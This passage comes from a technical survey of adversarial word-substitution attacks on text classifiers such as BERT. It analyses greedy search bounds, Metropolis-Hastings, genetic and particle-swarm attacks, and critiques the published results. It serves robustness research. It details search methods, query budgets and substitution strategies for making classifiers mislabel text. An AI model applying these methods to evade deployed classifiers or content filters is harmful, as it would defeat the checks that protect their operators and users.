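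These results rule out relying on exact submodularity, at least for classifiers of that generation. They are much weaker evidence about how often searches get stuck, because an input fails the test if the inequality fails anywhere in its search space, by however small an amount. Converting a network's output into a probability can also cause violations by itself. Suppose every substitution adds 1 to the log-odds of a wrong label, whatever the other words are, and the log-odds start at −2. The probability goes from 0.12 to 0.27 to 0.50, so the first change adds 0.15 and the second adds 0.23. The score is not submodular, but a greedy search still finds the optimum because the words do not interact in their effect on the log-odds.

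Rescaling the score without changing the order of the texts does not change which texts are local optima, but it can create or remove submodularity. The example with "cinema" and "get" still violates submodularity when the score is measured in log-odds. At such low probabilities, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the probability by a nearly constant factor. "Get" multiplies it by 1.12 in the original text and by 1.18 after "cinema", so the two words reinforce each other slightly.

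### What greedy search can guarantee

Even a submodular score does not ensure that greedy search finds the best text. What it guarantees depends on the score and on which combinations of changes the attack may use:

| Score | Limit on changes | Share of the best score that greedy search guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone and submodular | Total number only | 1 − 1/e, about 63% |
| Monotone and submodular | One substitute per word | 1/2 |
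| Submodular, but an extra change can cut it to a fraction m of its value | One substitute per word | m/2 |
| Monotone and nearly submodular | One substitute per word | No fixed share |

*Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) gives the standard proof of the 63 percent figure. Suppose the search may make k changes. The k changes in the best solution would together close the whole gap between the current score and the best one. With diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and greedy search picks a change at least as good. After k steps, no more than (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37 percent.

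The proof assumes that the changes in the best solution are still available. In a word-substitution attack they may not be, because choosing one substitute for a word rules out the others. Mathematicians call this constraint a partition matroid. Liu and colleagues cite the 1 − 1/e guarantee for this setting too, but it holds only when the only constraint is a limit on the total number of changes. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (Buchbinder and Feldman, 2024) gives the correct figure for partition matroids, which is one half.

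A second constructed example shows how greedy search can lose half the score. One word has two substitutes, p and q, and another word has one, r. The original text scores almost zero. Both p and r remove the same evidence for the true label, while q removes different evidence:

| Substitutes in the text | Score |
|---|---|
| p | 0.46 |
| q | 0.45 |
| r | 0.45 |
| p and r | 0.46 |
| q and r | 0.90 |

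This score is monotone and submodular. Greedy search picks p first. After that, r adds nothing and q is no longer available, so the search ends at 0.46, just over half of the best score.

The text with only p is also a local optimum, since adding r leaves the score at 0.46 and exchanging p for q or r lowers it to 0.45. Local optima can therefore occur even with submodularity, but submodularity limits how bad they can be. Filmus and Ward (2012), in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, give the limit as half the best score when the search changes one element at a time. At a local optimum, exchanging the current substitute for the one in the best text never helps, so no change in the best text could add more to the score than the change already made to the same word. Together, the best text's changes could therefore at most double the score.

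Filmus and Ward also found a way to avoid the worst local optima without enlarging the neighbourhood. Their search uses a different score, which favours solutions that remain good when some of their elements are removed at random. A poor local optimum under the original score is not necessarily a local optimum under the new one.

Lei and colleagues' 1 − 1/e guarantee is consistent with this because their search chooses positions instead of substitutes, so the only limit is on the number of positions. But computing their score exactly requires trying every combination of substitutes at the chosen positions. With five substitutes or the original word at each of ten positions, there are 6^10, or about 60 million, combinations. A practical greedy search avoids this by keeping the substitutes it has already chosen, which lowers its guarantee to one half.

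The guarantee is weaker still if extra changes can lower the score. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) measures this with a number m, defined so that an extra set of changes never cuts the score below m times its previous value. Greedy search then guarantees m/2 of the best score. In the A-B-C example, adding A to B and C cuts the score from 0.60 to 0.40, so m is two thirds, and the guarantee would be one third if the score were submodular. Other methods can improve on greedy search here, but Buchbinder and Feldman cite a proof that when extra changes can lower a submodular score, no method with a practical number of queries can guarantee more than 47.8 percent of the best score.

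### Does randomness improve the guarantee?

*Online Submodular Maximization* (Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) has results that bear directly on the claim that determinism is to blame. It studies a procedure that closely resembles a word-ranking search. The procedure goes through groups of options in some order and takes the best option from each, as a ranking search takes the best substitute for each word. With a fixed order and a monotone submodular score, it guarantees exactly one half of the best score. With a random order, it guarantees at least 50.96 percent on average, and in one case constructed in the paper it averages no more than 57.6 percent.

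The example with p, q and r shows why a random order can help. If the search starts with the second word, it picks r, then picks q because q now adds much more than p, and reaches 0.90. A random order does this half the time. The worst-case guarantee improves only slightly because in other cases most orders are about equally bad.

For years, randomised methods had clearly better theoretical guarantees than deterministic ones. The one-half guarantee for greedy search dates from 1978, and about three decades later a randomised method reached 1 − 1/e, the best possible. *Deterministic (1/2 + ε)-Approximation for Submodular Maximization over a Matroid* (Buchbinder, Feldman and Garg, 2018) gave the first deterministic method to beat one half for the general problem, with a guarantee of 50.08 percent. In 2024, Buchbinder and Feldman gave a deterministic method whose guarantee can be made arbitrarily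 close to 1 − 1/e. Much like Filmus and Ward's method, it uses a modified score to choose exchanges. Randomness therefore does not improve the best guarantee for monotone submodular scores, although a randomised version of the 2024 method needs fewer queries on large problems.

The picture changes once the score is only nearly submodular, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues found in real classifiers. Researchers measure the departure with the submodularity ratio γ, the smallest value of

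(sum of the gains from each change alone) / (gain from making the changes together).

A ratio of 1 means the score is submodular. In the A-B-C example, changing B and C gives a ratio of 0.15/0.50, or 0.3. *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints* (2017) presents a randomised greedy method that guarantees (1 + 1/γ)^−2 of the best score for a monotone function. This guarantee is only 11 percent at γ = 0.5, but it does not shrink as the problem grows.

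Ordinary greedy search has no such lower bound. Feldman and Ward (2026), in *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint*, proved this with an example that is easy to restate as word substitution. One word has two substitutes, *v* and *o*, and every other word has one. At the start, *v* raises the score twice as much as *o*, so greedy search picks it. But *o* would have made the changes to the other words raise the score far more. As the number of words grows, the share of the best possible score that greedy search reaches falls toward zero.

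Here a randomised method has a guarantee that the deterministic one lacks. Yet greedy search does not end at a local optimum, because exchanging v for o in the final text would produce the best text in one move. The search fails because it cannot undo its first choice, and a deterministic exchange would fix this as well as a random choice would.

### Bounds for real attacks

Liu and colleagues derived a bound that does not require submodularity at all. For any local optimum S and the best text C,

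2f(S) + f(V \ S) ≥ f(C) + correction,

where V is the set of all substitutes and V \ S contains every substitute that S leaves out. The correction depends on how far the score departs from submodularity. It is zero or positive for a submodular score, so either S or V \ S must then reach at least one third of the best score.

V \ S is a possible text only if it gives no word two substitutes. In the A-B-C example, each word has only one substitute, so V \ S is possible. If S changes only A, then V \ S changes B and C, which flips the label. Liu and colleagues' search method tests V \ S as its last step, so it would succeed on this example. But if any word has more than two substitutes, V \ S is impossible. Liu and colleagues then set its score to zero and conclude that S reaches at least half of the best score. This conclusion holds for a monotone score, where the one-half bound applies anyway.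 It does not follow for a score that extra changes can lower, because setting impossible combinations to zero breaks the submodularity that the proof needs.

Without submodularity, the correction is negative and can make the bound useless. It depends mainly on how far the separate gains of two changes fall short of their joint gain in the worst case, which is 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35 in the A-B-C example. The resulting lower bound on 2f(S) + f(V \ S) is 0.25, while the actual value is 1.20.

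The bound is even weaker for longer texts because it multiplies the shortfall by a number that grows with the search space. If there are 100 possible substitutions, the local optimum has three changes, and the best text has four different ones, the multiplier is close to 290. A shortfall of only 0.01 then lowers the bound by almost 2.9, which makes it negative because no score exceeds 1.

Liu and colleagues found one case where the bound was informative. They picked a short film review at random, tried every text in its search space against BERT, and calculated that any local optimum their method reached would score at least close to 0.5. But they had to try every text to calculate this, so they already knew the best one, and an attacker cannot use the bound to decide in advance whether a search is worth running.

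### A good score may not flip the label

All these guarantees concern the score, but an attack succeeds only if the label changes. Suppose the best text scores 0.90 and a search is guaranteed to reach at least half of that, or 0.45. With two labels, the attack needs a score of 0.50, so it can fail even though the guarantee holds and a successful text exists. This happens in the example with p, q and r, where the search stops at 0.46.

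For a monotone score, a guarantee of one half means that the search reaches at least the midpoint between the original score and the best one. This can ensure success only if the classifier was already unsure about the original text. If the best score is 0.90, an original score of 0.20 gives a midpoint of 0.55, which is high enough to ensure success, but an original score of 0.01 gives 0.455, which is too low.

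With two labels, the 63 percent guarantee ensures a flip whenever the best score is above about 0.79. It can't ensure one with four labels, because a flip isn't certain until the score reaches 0.75, and 63 percent of a perfect score is only 0.63.

The same threshold makes many local optima harmless to the attack. An attack that reaches a score of 0.55 against a two-label classifier has succeeded, even if no single change would raise the score further and another text would score 0.99. Most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so a local optimum can block them only if it lies below the threshold and on the search's path.

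## Searches that accept some worse texts at random

A search that changes one word at a time can leave a local optimum only by accepting a text that is no better, and usually worse. The Metropolis-Hastings rule uses chance to decide when to accept such a text. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the first version in 1953 for simulations in physics, and W. K. Hastings extended it in 1970. Guo and colleagues modeled the sampling step in LBA, their 2026 hard-label attack, on this rule.

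### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

The rule needs two ingredients. One is a target distribution π, which gives every text a weight. The other is a way of proposing a new text x′ from the current text x, with a known probability q(x′ | x). The search accepts the proposal with probability

α(x′ | x) = min{1, [π(x′) / π(x)] × [q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)]}.

The search draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below α, the search moves to x′. Otherwise it stays at x and proposes another text.

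The ratio π(x′)/π(x) compares the weights of the two texts. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the search always accepts a text with a higher weight and accepts a text with half the weight half the time. The second ratio corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. If the search proposes replacing "movie" with "film" ten times as often as the reverse, the correction for moving to "film" is one tenth, so the search doesn't favor "film" just because it proposes it more often. Only ratios of π appear in the formula, so the attacker doesn't need to add up the weights of all the texts in the search space.

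In the A-B-C example, with π proportional to the score, each step picks one of the three words with equal probability and proposes changing it, or restoring it if it has already been changed. From the local optimum, where only A has changed and the score is 0.30, the search accepts the text with A and B changed with probability 0.28/0.30, or 0.93. It accepts the text with A and C changed with probability 0.97 and the original text with probability 0.33. From the text with A and B changed, it always accepts a proposal to change C as well. From there, it always accepts a proposal to restore A, which leaves B and C changed and flips the label. Starting from the local optimum, the search takes about 10.8 proposals on average to reach the text with B and C changed.

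That is not a good result for so small a problem. A search that accepted every flip would need 10 proposals on average, and trying the seven altered texts one after another would take at most seven queries. The rule uses up proposals on moves it rejects and on texts it has already visited. It can help only when the search space is too large for an unguided search.

### Where a search can use chance

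A search can use randomness to choose where to start, what to propose or what to accept. Papers that recommend random search often don't distinguish between these uses, but the A-B-C example gives a different result for each.

- **A random start.** A greedy search that may also restore words reaches B and C from six of the eight possible texts. It fails only from the original text and from A. Picking the starting text at random therefore gives it a 75 percent chance of success, although every later step is deterministic.
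- **Random proposals.** A search that starts from the original text, flips words at random and keeps only improvements succeeds half the time. It fails whenever it arrives at A, because nothing can move it from there.
- **Random acceptance.** The Metropolis-Hastings search always succeeds if it runs long enough, because it can leave A.

Random starting points and random proposals change a search's chance of reaching a local optimum, but only random acceptance lets it leave one. The attacks below all start from the original text, so they use randomness only in choosing which texts to propose and which to accept.

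### MHA

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, wanted adversarial texts that read well. Their Metropolis-Hastings attack, MHA, uses the target

π(x) ∝ LM(x) × C(ỹ | x),

where LM(x) is the probability that a language model gives the text and C(ỹ | x) is the probability that the victim model gives a wrong label ỹ. Because the two are multiplied, a text needs both to get a high weight.

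MHA goes through the words in reading order and replaces, inserts or deletes a word at each position. For a replacement, two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, select 30 candidates. MHA queries the victim model with each candidate in place and draws one with probability proportional to π. A replacement therefore takes about 30 queries, which is consistent with the limits of 200 proposals and 6,000 queries that Zhang and colleagues set.

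When MHA draws the word this way, the candidate's higher weight and its higher chance of being proposed cancel in the acceptance formula, so α is exactly 1 if the current word is among the 30 candidates. If it is not, α is 0, because MHA could never propose changing the word back. For replacements, MHA therefore chooses among better and worse texts when it proposes a word.

The tests used small networks from before BERT. On long film reviews, MHA and an earlier genetic attack both succeeded 98.7 percent of the time, with MHA averaging 1,372 queries and the genetic attack 1,428. On pairs of sentences, where the classifier decides whether one follows from the other, MHA succeeded 86.6 percent of the time and the genetic attack 76.8 percent. A second version of MHA used the victim model's gradients to select candidates, which cut the average on film reviews to 748 queries. On those reviews,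 selecting better candidates saved far more queries than switching from a genetic search to Metropolis-Hastings. The genetic attack is also random, so the comparison doesn't show whether random searches beat deterministic ones.

MHA also did not require replacement words to keep the sentence's meaning. In one sentence pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth. MHA changed the second from "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car". The second sentence no longer followed from the first, and the classifier labeled the pair correctly, but the attack still counted as a success.

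### Fraud's Bargain Attack

Fraud's Bargain Attack, by Ni and colleagues, can insert and remove words as well as replace them. It proposes an insertion with probability 0.2, a replacement with probability 0.6 and a removal with probability 0.2. It chooses the position at random, favouring important words. New words come from a language model that fills in a blank and, for replacements, also from the old word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Removal can produce only one result at each position, so the attack carries out proposed removals only occasionally to avoid repeatedly proposing the same shortened text.

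The target adds two terms:

π(x′) ∝ R(x′) + λ Sem(x′, x).

Sem is the similarity between the altered and original texts, and λ sets its weight. R is the usual score, capped at 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of labels and a flip is certain. Once R reaches the cap, the search can improve the target only by keeping the text closer to the original. With four labels the cap is 0.75, so raising R to 0.75 still improves the target even if the label has already flipped at a lower score.

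The attack runs for a fixed number of steps and stores every text it visits. It continues making queries after its first success, then returns the successful text with the fewest changes.

### Reversible Jump Attack

Reversible Jump Attack, by Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), also draws the number of changed words at random. Its name comes from a version of Metropolis-Hastings that can move between solutions with different numbers of parts. At each step the attack proposes to change one more word or restore one. If l₁ is the total importance of the words changed so far and l₂ that of the remaining words,

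probability of restoring a word = exp(l₁) / [exp(l₁) + exp(l₂)].

The exponentials make the choice of whether to propose a restoration very sensitive to the scale of the totals. With totals of 1 and 2, the attack proposes a restoration 27 percent of the time. With totals of 1 and 11, it does so only about once in 22,000 steps, and the number of changed words is hardly random any more.

The attack then picks the word uniformly at random, regardless of its importance. To replace a word, it draws a substitute from the words that appear in both a language model's candidates and HowNet's.

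Picking words with equal probability matters in the review about thrillers, where changing "because" to "as" flipped the label. The paper gives "because" an importance of −0.1, compared with 14.1 for "movie". Reversible Jump Attack has a one in ten chance of picking "because" for its first change to the ten-word review. Fraud's Bargain Attack applies a softmax to importance, and with these values it would pick "because" about once in two million draws. An attack can therefore choose words at random and still follow the importance ranking almost as rigidly as PWWS does.

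The target multiplies its two terms instead of adding them:

π(x′) ∝ [1 − F_y(x′)] × Sem(x, x′).

This strongly affects which worse texts the search accepts. Suppose the original text scores 0.01, and an altered text with a similarity of 0.9 fools a two-label classifier with a score of 0.60. Fraud's Bargain Attack, with λ set to 1, gives the original a weight of 1.01 and the altered text a weight of 1.40. Reversible Jump Attack gives them weights of 0.01 and 0.54. If proposals were symmetric, Fraud's Bargain Attack would accept a move from the altered text back to the original with probability 0.72, and Reversible Jump Attack would accept it with probability 0.02.

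A second procedure, Metropolis-Hastings modification reduction, is meant to undo unnecessary changes. For each changed word, it proposes to keep the substitute with probability exp(I)/[1 + exp(I)], where I is the word's importance. The chance that it proposes restoring the original word is therefore 50 percent if the importance is zero and 12 percent if it is 2. The procedure then applies the acceptance rule to the new text as a whole. Next, it draws new substitutes for the words that are still changed and applies the rule again. The main search continues from the resulting text, and the two procedures alternate.

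Against BERT, the reduction step lowered the modification rate from 15.3 to 11.2 percent on short film reviews and from 5.9 to 4.3 percent on long ones. When Ni and colleagues applied it to the output of other attacks, including PWWS and TextFooler, it lowered their modification rates too. An attacker can therefore keep a deterministic search and still lower its modification rate by adding this step.

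### What the theory guarantees

Both papers credit their results partly to randomness, which "helps skip the local optima". Ni and colleagues support this claim for Fraud's Bargain Attack with a theorem that the attack's proposals are aperiodic. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, a longer treatment of the same attack, repeats the theorem and its proof.

The proof shows that the search can get from any text to any other, which is irreducibility rather than aperiodicity. The search can insert all the words of the second text and then remove all the words of the first. Each step has a probability above zero, so the whole path does too. Aperiodicity means that the number of steps the search takes to return to a text is not always a multiple of some fixed number greater than one, such as two.

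In the A-B-C example, a search that accepts every flip is irreducible, because it can reach all eight texts. It is also periodic, because each flip adds or removes one change, so the search can return to A only after an even number of steps. Fraud's Bargain Attack is irreducible too, but it is aperiodic, because it sometimes leaves the text unchanged instead of carrying out a removal, and can therefore return to a text after an odd number of steps. The wrong name is a smaller problem than how little reachability guarantees.

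For two 20-word texts, the path in the proof takes 40 steps and passes through a 40-word jumble. If each step had a probability of one in a hundred, the path would have a probability of 10^−80. Other paths are shorter, but the theorem puts no useful limit on how long the search takes to find any of them. A deterministic program that tried every text in alphabetical order would also reach every text eventually.

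Metropolis-Hastings also has a convergence theorem, but it does not guarantee the best text either. After enough steps, the search visits each text in proportion to its weight. In the A-B-C example, the weights add up to 2.32, so the search spends 0.60/2.32, or 26 percent, of its time at the best text and 13 percent at the local optimum. The target of Fraud's Bargain Attack is so flat that if only one text in a thousand fooled the classifier, a search that followed the target exactly would spend well under one percent of its time on successful texts.

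A sharper target favours the best text more strongly, but it also makes the search less likely to leave a local optimum. Raising every score in the example to the tenth power would make the search spend 98 percent of its time on the best text, but the probability of accepting the step from A to A and B would fall from 0.93 to 0.50. At the hundredth power, that probability would be about 0.001.

An attack can save a good text the first time it visits one, so it does not need to converge. The number of proposals it makes before that visit matters, but neither theorem bounds this number for a realistic text. Ni and colleagues report the total variation distance between proposals and target, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, as a measure of how fast the search converges. Their search has a distance of 0.89 against BERT, lower than the other random attacks they measured,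 some of which exceed 1. Values above 1 are possible only on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2, and 0.89 is still far from zero on that scale.

In *R&R*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) gave up on exact sampling because Metropolis-Hastings needs very many steps in a space as large as that of all sentences. Their attack still accepts some worse texts at random, but it leaves out the correction for asymmetric proposals. This biases the search towards texts with higher scores, and they found that the bias made the attack more effective.

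### Does accepting worse texts help?

Ni and colleagues ran Fraud's Bargain Attack with and without its acceptance rule, using the same proposals. They compared both versions with PWWS and with CLARE, a deterministic attack that also fills in blanks with a language model and can insert words. The success rates against BERT classifiers were:

| Texts | Proposals only | With acceptance rule | PWWS | CLARE |
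|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items (AG's News) | 21.4% | 81.9% | 76.8% | 71.3% |
| Short texts with six emotions | 44.9% | 99.2% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Short film reviews | 52.4% | 99.3% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Long film reviews | 79.1% | 100.0% | 94.1% | 95.1% |

On news items, the acceptance rule raises the success rate from 21.39 to 81.90 percent. In a separate comparison of the versions with and without the rule, *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* shows that the rule also lowers the modification rate from 17.2 to 11.0 percent.

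But the version without the rule accepts every proposal, so random changes accumulate whether or not they help, and a text counts as a success only if the attack has changed less than a quarter of its words and its similarity to the original exceeds 0.5. The comparison proves that the search has to reject some bad proposals, but not that it gains anything by accepting a few of them, as the argument about local optima requires. A test of that argument would compare the rule with a version that accepts only improvements.

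Xu and colleagues made this comparison. Their attack, R&R, blanks out three consecutive words at random and uses a language model to fill the gap. It then computes a critique score, which combines the victim model's output with penalties for poor fluency and for similarity below 0.95. The attack accepts the new text if this score rises, and accepts it with probability e^−d if the score falls by d. For example, if similarity drops from 0.95 to 0.93 and nothing else changes, the score falls by 0.4 points and the attack accepts the text 67 percent of the time.

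The other version of the attack accepted a text only if the critique score rose. Xu and colleagues tested both versions on news items and on a fake-news dataset, and the version that sometimes accepted worse texts succeeded more often. They conclude that the stricter version gets stuck in local optima, but this is an inference, because they did not check the neighbours of its final texts. Their comparison is still the best direct evidence that random acceptance helps an attack on text.

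Both versions of R&R propose changes at random and differ only in whether they can accept a worse text, so comparing them does not provide evidence against determinism itself. A rule that accepted every text that was worse by less than a fixed amount would also let the search leave a shallow local optimum, with no randomness in the decision. R&R did not include a test of such a rule.

One of the most useful parts of R&R is a deterministic rollback step. After every ten rewrites, it goes through the changes from right to left and undoes each one that isn't needed to keep the wrong label. The attack did worst without rollback and better with a single rollback at the end. It did best with rollback throughout the search, because later rewrites could then improve the cleaned-up text.

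### Different search spaces

When a random attack beats a ranking attack, the reason may be that it has more texts to choose from. Ni and colleagues' own tests on news items suggest that this explains most of the lead of Fraud's Bargain Attack. The victim model here is a small network that they call TextCNN:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fraud's Bargain Attack, all moves | 93.12% |
| Fraud's Bargain Attack, replacements only | 87.01% |
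| PWWS | 85.31% |
| Fraud's Bargain Attack, words from WordNet only | 55.12% |

The full Fraud's Bargain Attack leads PWWS by 7.8 percentage points. Without insertions and removals, which PWWS cannot make, the lead shrinks to 1.7 points. Even then, the two attacks take their substitutes from different sources. When Fraud's Bargain Attack had to use WordNet, as PWWS does, its success rate was 30 points lower than that of PWWS.

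In this last comparison, the limits on similarity and modification may have affected the two attacks differently, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. PWWS changed an average of 16.5 percent of the words in that test and had an average similarity of 0.81, both well within the limits. With the same thesaurus, the deterministic search appears to have worked much better.

Reversible Jump Attack's success also depends on its source of substitutes. With its reduction step, it succeeded on 93.8 percent of the news items against the same kind of network when it combined HowNet with a language model. With HowNet alone, it succeeded on 85.1 percent, about the same as PWWS with WordNet. HowNet usually offers more substitutes than WordNet, so the random search needed at least as large a source to match PWWS.

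Ni and colleagues also tested MHA, which makes it possible to compare three attacks based on Metropolis-Hastings with a ranking attack:

| Victim model and texts | PWWS | MHA | Reversible Jump | Reversible Jump with reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news items | 76.8% | 41.2% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| BERT, six emotions | 91.8% | 77.1% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| BERT, short reviews | 93.9% | 84.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
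| BERT, long reviews | 99.0% | 79.9% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| TextCNN, news items | 85.3% | 70.0% | 88.3% | 93.8% |
| TextCNN, six emotions | 98.2% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 99.3% |
| TextCNN, short reviews | 98.1% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| TextCNN, long reviews | 99% | 91% | 95% | 100.0% |

Randomness does not appear to be the main advantage, since only one of the three attacks consistently does better than PWWS. MHA does worse than PWWS in all eight tests, and Reversible Jump Attack without the reduction step does better in four and worse in four. The full version does better in all eight, but it adds two more rounds of proposals to each iteration. The attacks also differ in their substitutes and in the number of texts they try, so even the full version's results cannot be attributed to random acceptance.

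### Running times and mismatched labels

Neither of Ni and colleagues' papers reports how many queries the attacks made. Both give seconds per text instead, and on the emotion dataset with BERT their figures conflict:

| Seconds per text | Fraud's Bargain paper | Reversible Jump paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | PWWS | PWWS |
| 73.8 | Particle swarm attack | Particle swarm attack |
| 162.4 | A2T, a ranking attack | Faster genetic attack |
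| 414.0 | Faster genetic attack | MHA |
| 707.9 | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack |

The same genetic attack takes 414.0 seconds in one paper and 162.4 seconds in the other. Because exactly the same numbers appear in both papers, a labeling error is more likely than a change in speed. The published journal version of the Reversible Jump paper has the same labels as the preprint.

The success rates show a similar coincidence. For news items, emotions and short reviews, the first paper's results for A2T match the second paper's results for an older genetic attack to the first decimal place, against both victim models. Two unrelated attacks are very unlikely to agree in all six cases. A2T ranks words and the genetic attack searches at random, so at least one paper has probably credited results to the wrong kind of search. Comparisons with PWWS are safer because its figures for these three datasets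 match in both papers.

Going by the reported times, ranking attacks are much faster. PWWS took 0.7 seconds per text, compared with 56.2 for Reversible Jump Attack with reduction and 120.2 for Fraud's Bargain Attack. On short film reviews, Xu and colleagues report 0.45 seconds for TextFooler and 15.8 for R&R. Much of the difference may come from running language models and sentence encoders on the attacker's own computer, which takes time but uses no queries.

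The number of queries can be estimated roughly from the algorithms. Each decision to accept or reject a proposed text requires a query to the victim model, and Reversible Jump Attack with reduction makes up to three such decisions per iteration. Its results on short film reviews levelled off after about 100 iterations, which would take up to 300 queries, plus about 20 to measure word importance. TextFooler averaged 166 queries on reviews of similar length. R&R rewrites 50 copies of a text at once for up to 200 rounds, so a single attack can take 10,000 queries, not counting any for rollback.

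## Searches that keep a population of texts

A population-based search keeps many texts at once, so it can hold weaker ones alongside the best and combine them later, whereas a search that keeps only one text has to give it up to leave a local optimum. Text attacks mostly use two kinds of population-based search: genetic algorithms, which combine pairs of texts to make new ones, and particle swarms, which move texts towards the best ones found so far.

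### The genetic algorithm

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built a word-substitution attack on a genetic algorithm that runs as follows:

1. **First population.** Make 60 copies of the original text and mutate each one once.
2. **Fitness.** Score each text by the probability of the wrong label that the attack wants. Stop if any text gets that label.
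3. **Survival of the best.** Copy the highest-scoring text into the next generation unchanged.
4. **Choice of parents.** For each of the other 59 places, draw two texts with probability proportional to their fitness.
5. **Crossover.** Build a child by taking each word from either parent with equal probability.
6. **Mutation.** Mutate the child once, then return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

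A mutation picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in an embedding space. It takes the eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that a language model rates as fitting the sentence best, and queries the victim model with each. It then inserts the one that gives the target label the highest probability, so it chooses the word randomly but the substitute greedily. As the procedure is written, mutation makes the change even when all four substitutes lower that probability, so worse texts can enter the population.

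In one example, a review included the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and it also changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier rated the original review negative with 78.0 percent confidence and the altered one positive with 59.8 percent confidence.

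### What crossover does in the A-B-C example

Greedy search fails on the A-B-C example because it keeps A, which scores 0.30, and discards B at 0.20 and C at 0.15. A genetic algorithm can keep all three texts. If it picks B and C as parents, the child has the original word at the first position, because both parents do. The child inherits B's substitute and C's substitute independently, each with probability 1/2, so it has both with probability 1/4. The other equally likely children are B alone, C alone and the original text.

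The fitness rule makes B and C a fairly rare pair of parents. If the population has equal numbers of A, B and C, two draws give one B and one C about 14 percent of the time, so about 3.6 percent of children combine them. Among 59 children, the chance that at least one combines them is 88 percent.

The algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues mutates every child before it queries the result, so it would never test the B-and-C child as crossover made it. In this example it would probably succeed through mutation instead, since a child that carries only B becomes the successful text whenever mutation picks C. The population escapes the local optimum mainly because it kept both B and C, and crossover is just one way to use them. Crossover helps more when each parent has several useful changes, which mutation would have to rebuild one at a time. It can also drop changes. When two parents share no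 changes, their child keeps, on average, half of their combined total.

With three words and 60 texts, the first population is practically certain to contain B and C. In a longer review, if mutation picks among 100 words with equal probability, 60 mutations change about 45 of them and cover any particular pair only about one time in five. Later generations have to find the changes that the first one missed.

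### Does the population help?

Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of texts, with a baseline that repeatedly applied the same mutation to a single text. Both attacked a recurrent network that classified film reviews of up to 100 words, and each was allowed to change at most a fifth of the words. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 97 percent of the reviews and changed 14.7 percent of the words, while the baseline succeeded on 52 percent and changed 19 percent.

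Both attacks choose words at random and substitutes greedily, so comparing them does not test random against deterministic search. The comparison attributes a large gain to the population, but the genetic algorithm could also make far more queries. At four queries per mutation, it can make nearly 5,000 queries in 20 generations. The baseline reaches its limit after changing 20 words, which takes about 80 queries if it never picks the same word twice. A fairer baseline would have restarted from the original review until it had used as many queries as the genetic algorithm.

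The genetic algorithm succeeded 70 percent of the time on pairs of sentences, where it could change only the second sentence. These second sentences average nine words, so the 25 percent limit allowed only two changes. The baseline never succeeded under that limit.

Later versions mostly changed how the algorithm picks and replaces words. Singh and colleagues list a faster variant that Robin Jia and colleagues published in 2019 and a 2021 version that first ranks words by deletion. The 2021 version replaces all the influential words at the start and uses the genetic algorithm only to search over substitutes. This shrinks the search space, but choosing positions early brings back a weakness of word ranking. An improved version by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues, which TextAttack includes, limits replacements at any one position to five. The original algorithm looks for neighbours of the current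 word, so without a limit, repeated mutations can carry a word far from its original meaning.

### Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation is a 1995 method for continuous problems, loosely modelled on flocks of birds. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to word substitution. Each of 60 particles has a position, which is a text, and a velocity, which is a list with one number for each word. The numbers determine how likely each word is to change when the particle moves. Every particle starts as the original text with one random substitution, and the numbers in its velocity start at random values between −1 and 1.

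The search remembers the best text that each particle has visited, its individual best, and the best text that any of them has visited, the global best. It updates the velocity v of each word by

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(individual best, current) + I(global best, current)],

where I is 1 if the two texts have the same word at that position and −1 if they differ. The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity survives. It falls in equal steps from 0.8 to 0.2 over 20 iterations.

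Each particle then moves towards its individual best with a probability that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. Next, it moves towards the global best with a probability that rises from 0.2 to 0.8. In either move, it copies each word from that best text with probability sigmoid(v), where sigmoid turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero.

Finally, the particle may mutate with probability 1 − 2m, where m is the share of words already changed. This probability is zero once half the words have changed. For example, a 20-word text with two changed words mutates with probability 0.8.

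### A velocity update with an odd sign

Suppose a particle has "movie" where its individual best and the global best both have "film". Its velocity for that word is 0.5, and the search is halfway through, so ω is 0.5. The printed formula gives

v = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = −0.75,

and sigmoid(−0.75) is 0.32. If the particle already had "film", the velocity would be 1.25 and the probability 0.78. But copying "film" over "film" changes nothing. The formula thus gives a high probability of copying where copying has no effect, and a low one where it would bring the particle closer to the best texts.

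Each move goes ahead with probability 0.5 at this stage, so the particle ends up with "film" 29 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent if the signs were reversed. The rule as printed still pulls particles towards the best texts, but more slowly than the comparison to a flock suggests.

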